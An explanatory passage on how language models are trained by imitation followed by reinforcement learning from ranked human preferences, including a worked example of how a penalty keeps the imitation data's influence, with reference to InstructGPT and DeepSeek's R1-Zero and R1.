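This combination is most widely used to train language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual sequence in 2022, although OpenAI had trained a summarisation model in much the same way two years earlier. People first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model. People preferred the resulting answers to those of models trained by imitation alone.

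The penalty gives the imitation data a lasting influence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the imitation model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward and κ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for this objective gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/κ).

Suppose an excellent answer has a reward 5κ higher than all the others. If the imitation model gives that answer 0.1 per cent of the time, the final model gives it about 13 per cent of the time. If better examples raise the initial rate to 5 per cent, the final rate is about 89 per cent. So the final model can be much better than the examples, but good examples still help. In practice they may matter more than the formula implies, because a model can't learn from an answer that never comes up during training.

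Direct evidence about the quality of these examples is harder to find than evidence about the method as a whole. In their experiment with incomplete demonstrators, Kim and colleagues trained a model only to score answers, not to write them. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without having it imitate any written answers after its initial training on text. It became very good at mathematics, so it could find correct solutions without good examples to imitate. However, its rewards came from automatic checks, which work only when a program can verify the answer. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained its successor, R1, on several thousand worked examples.
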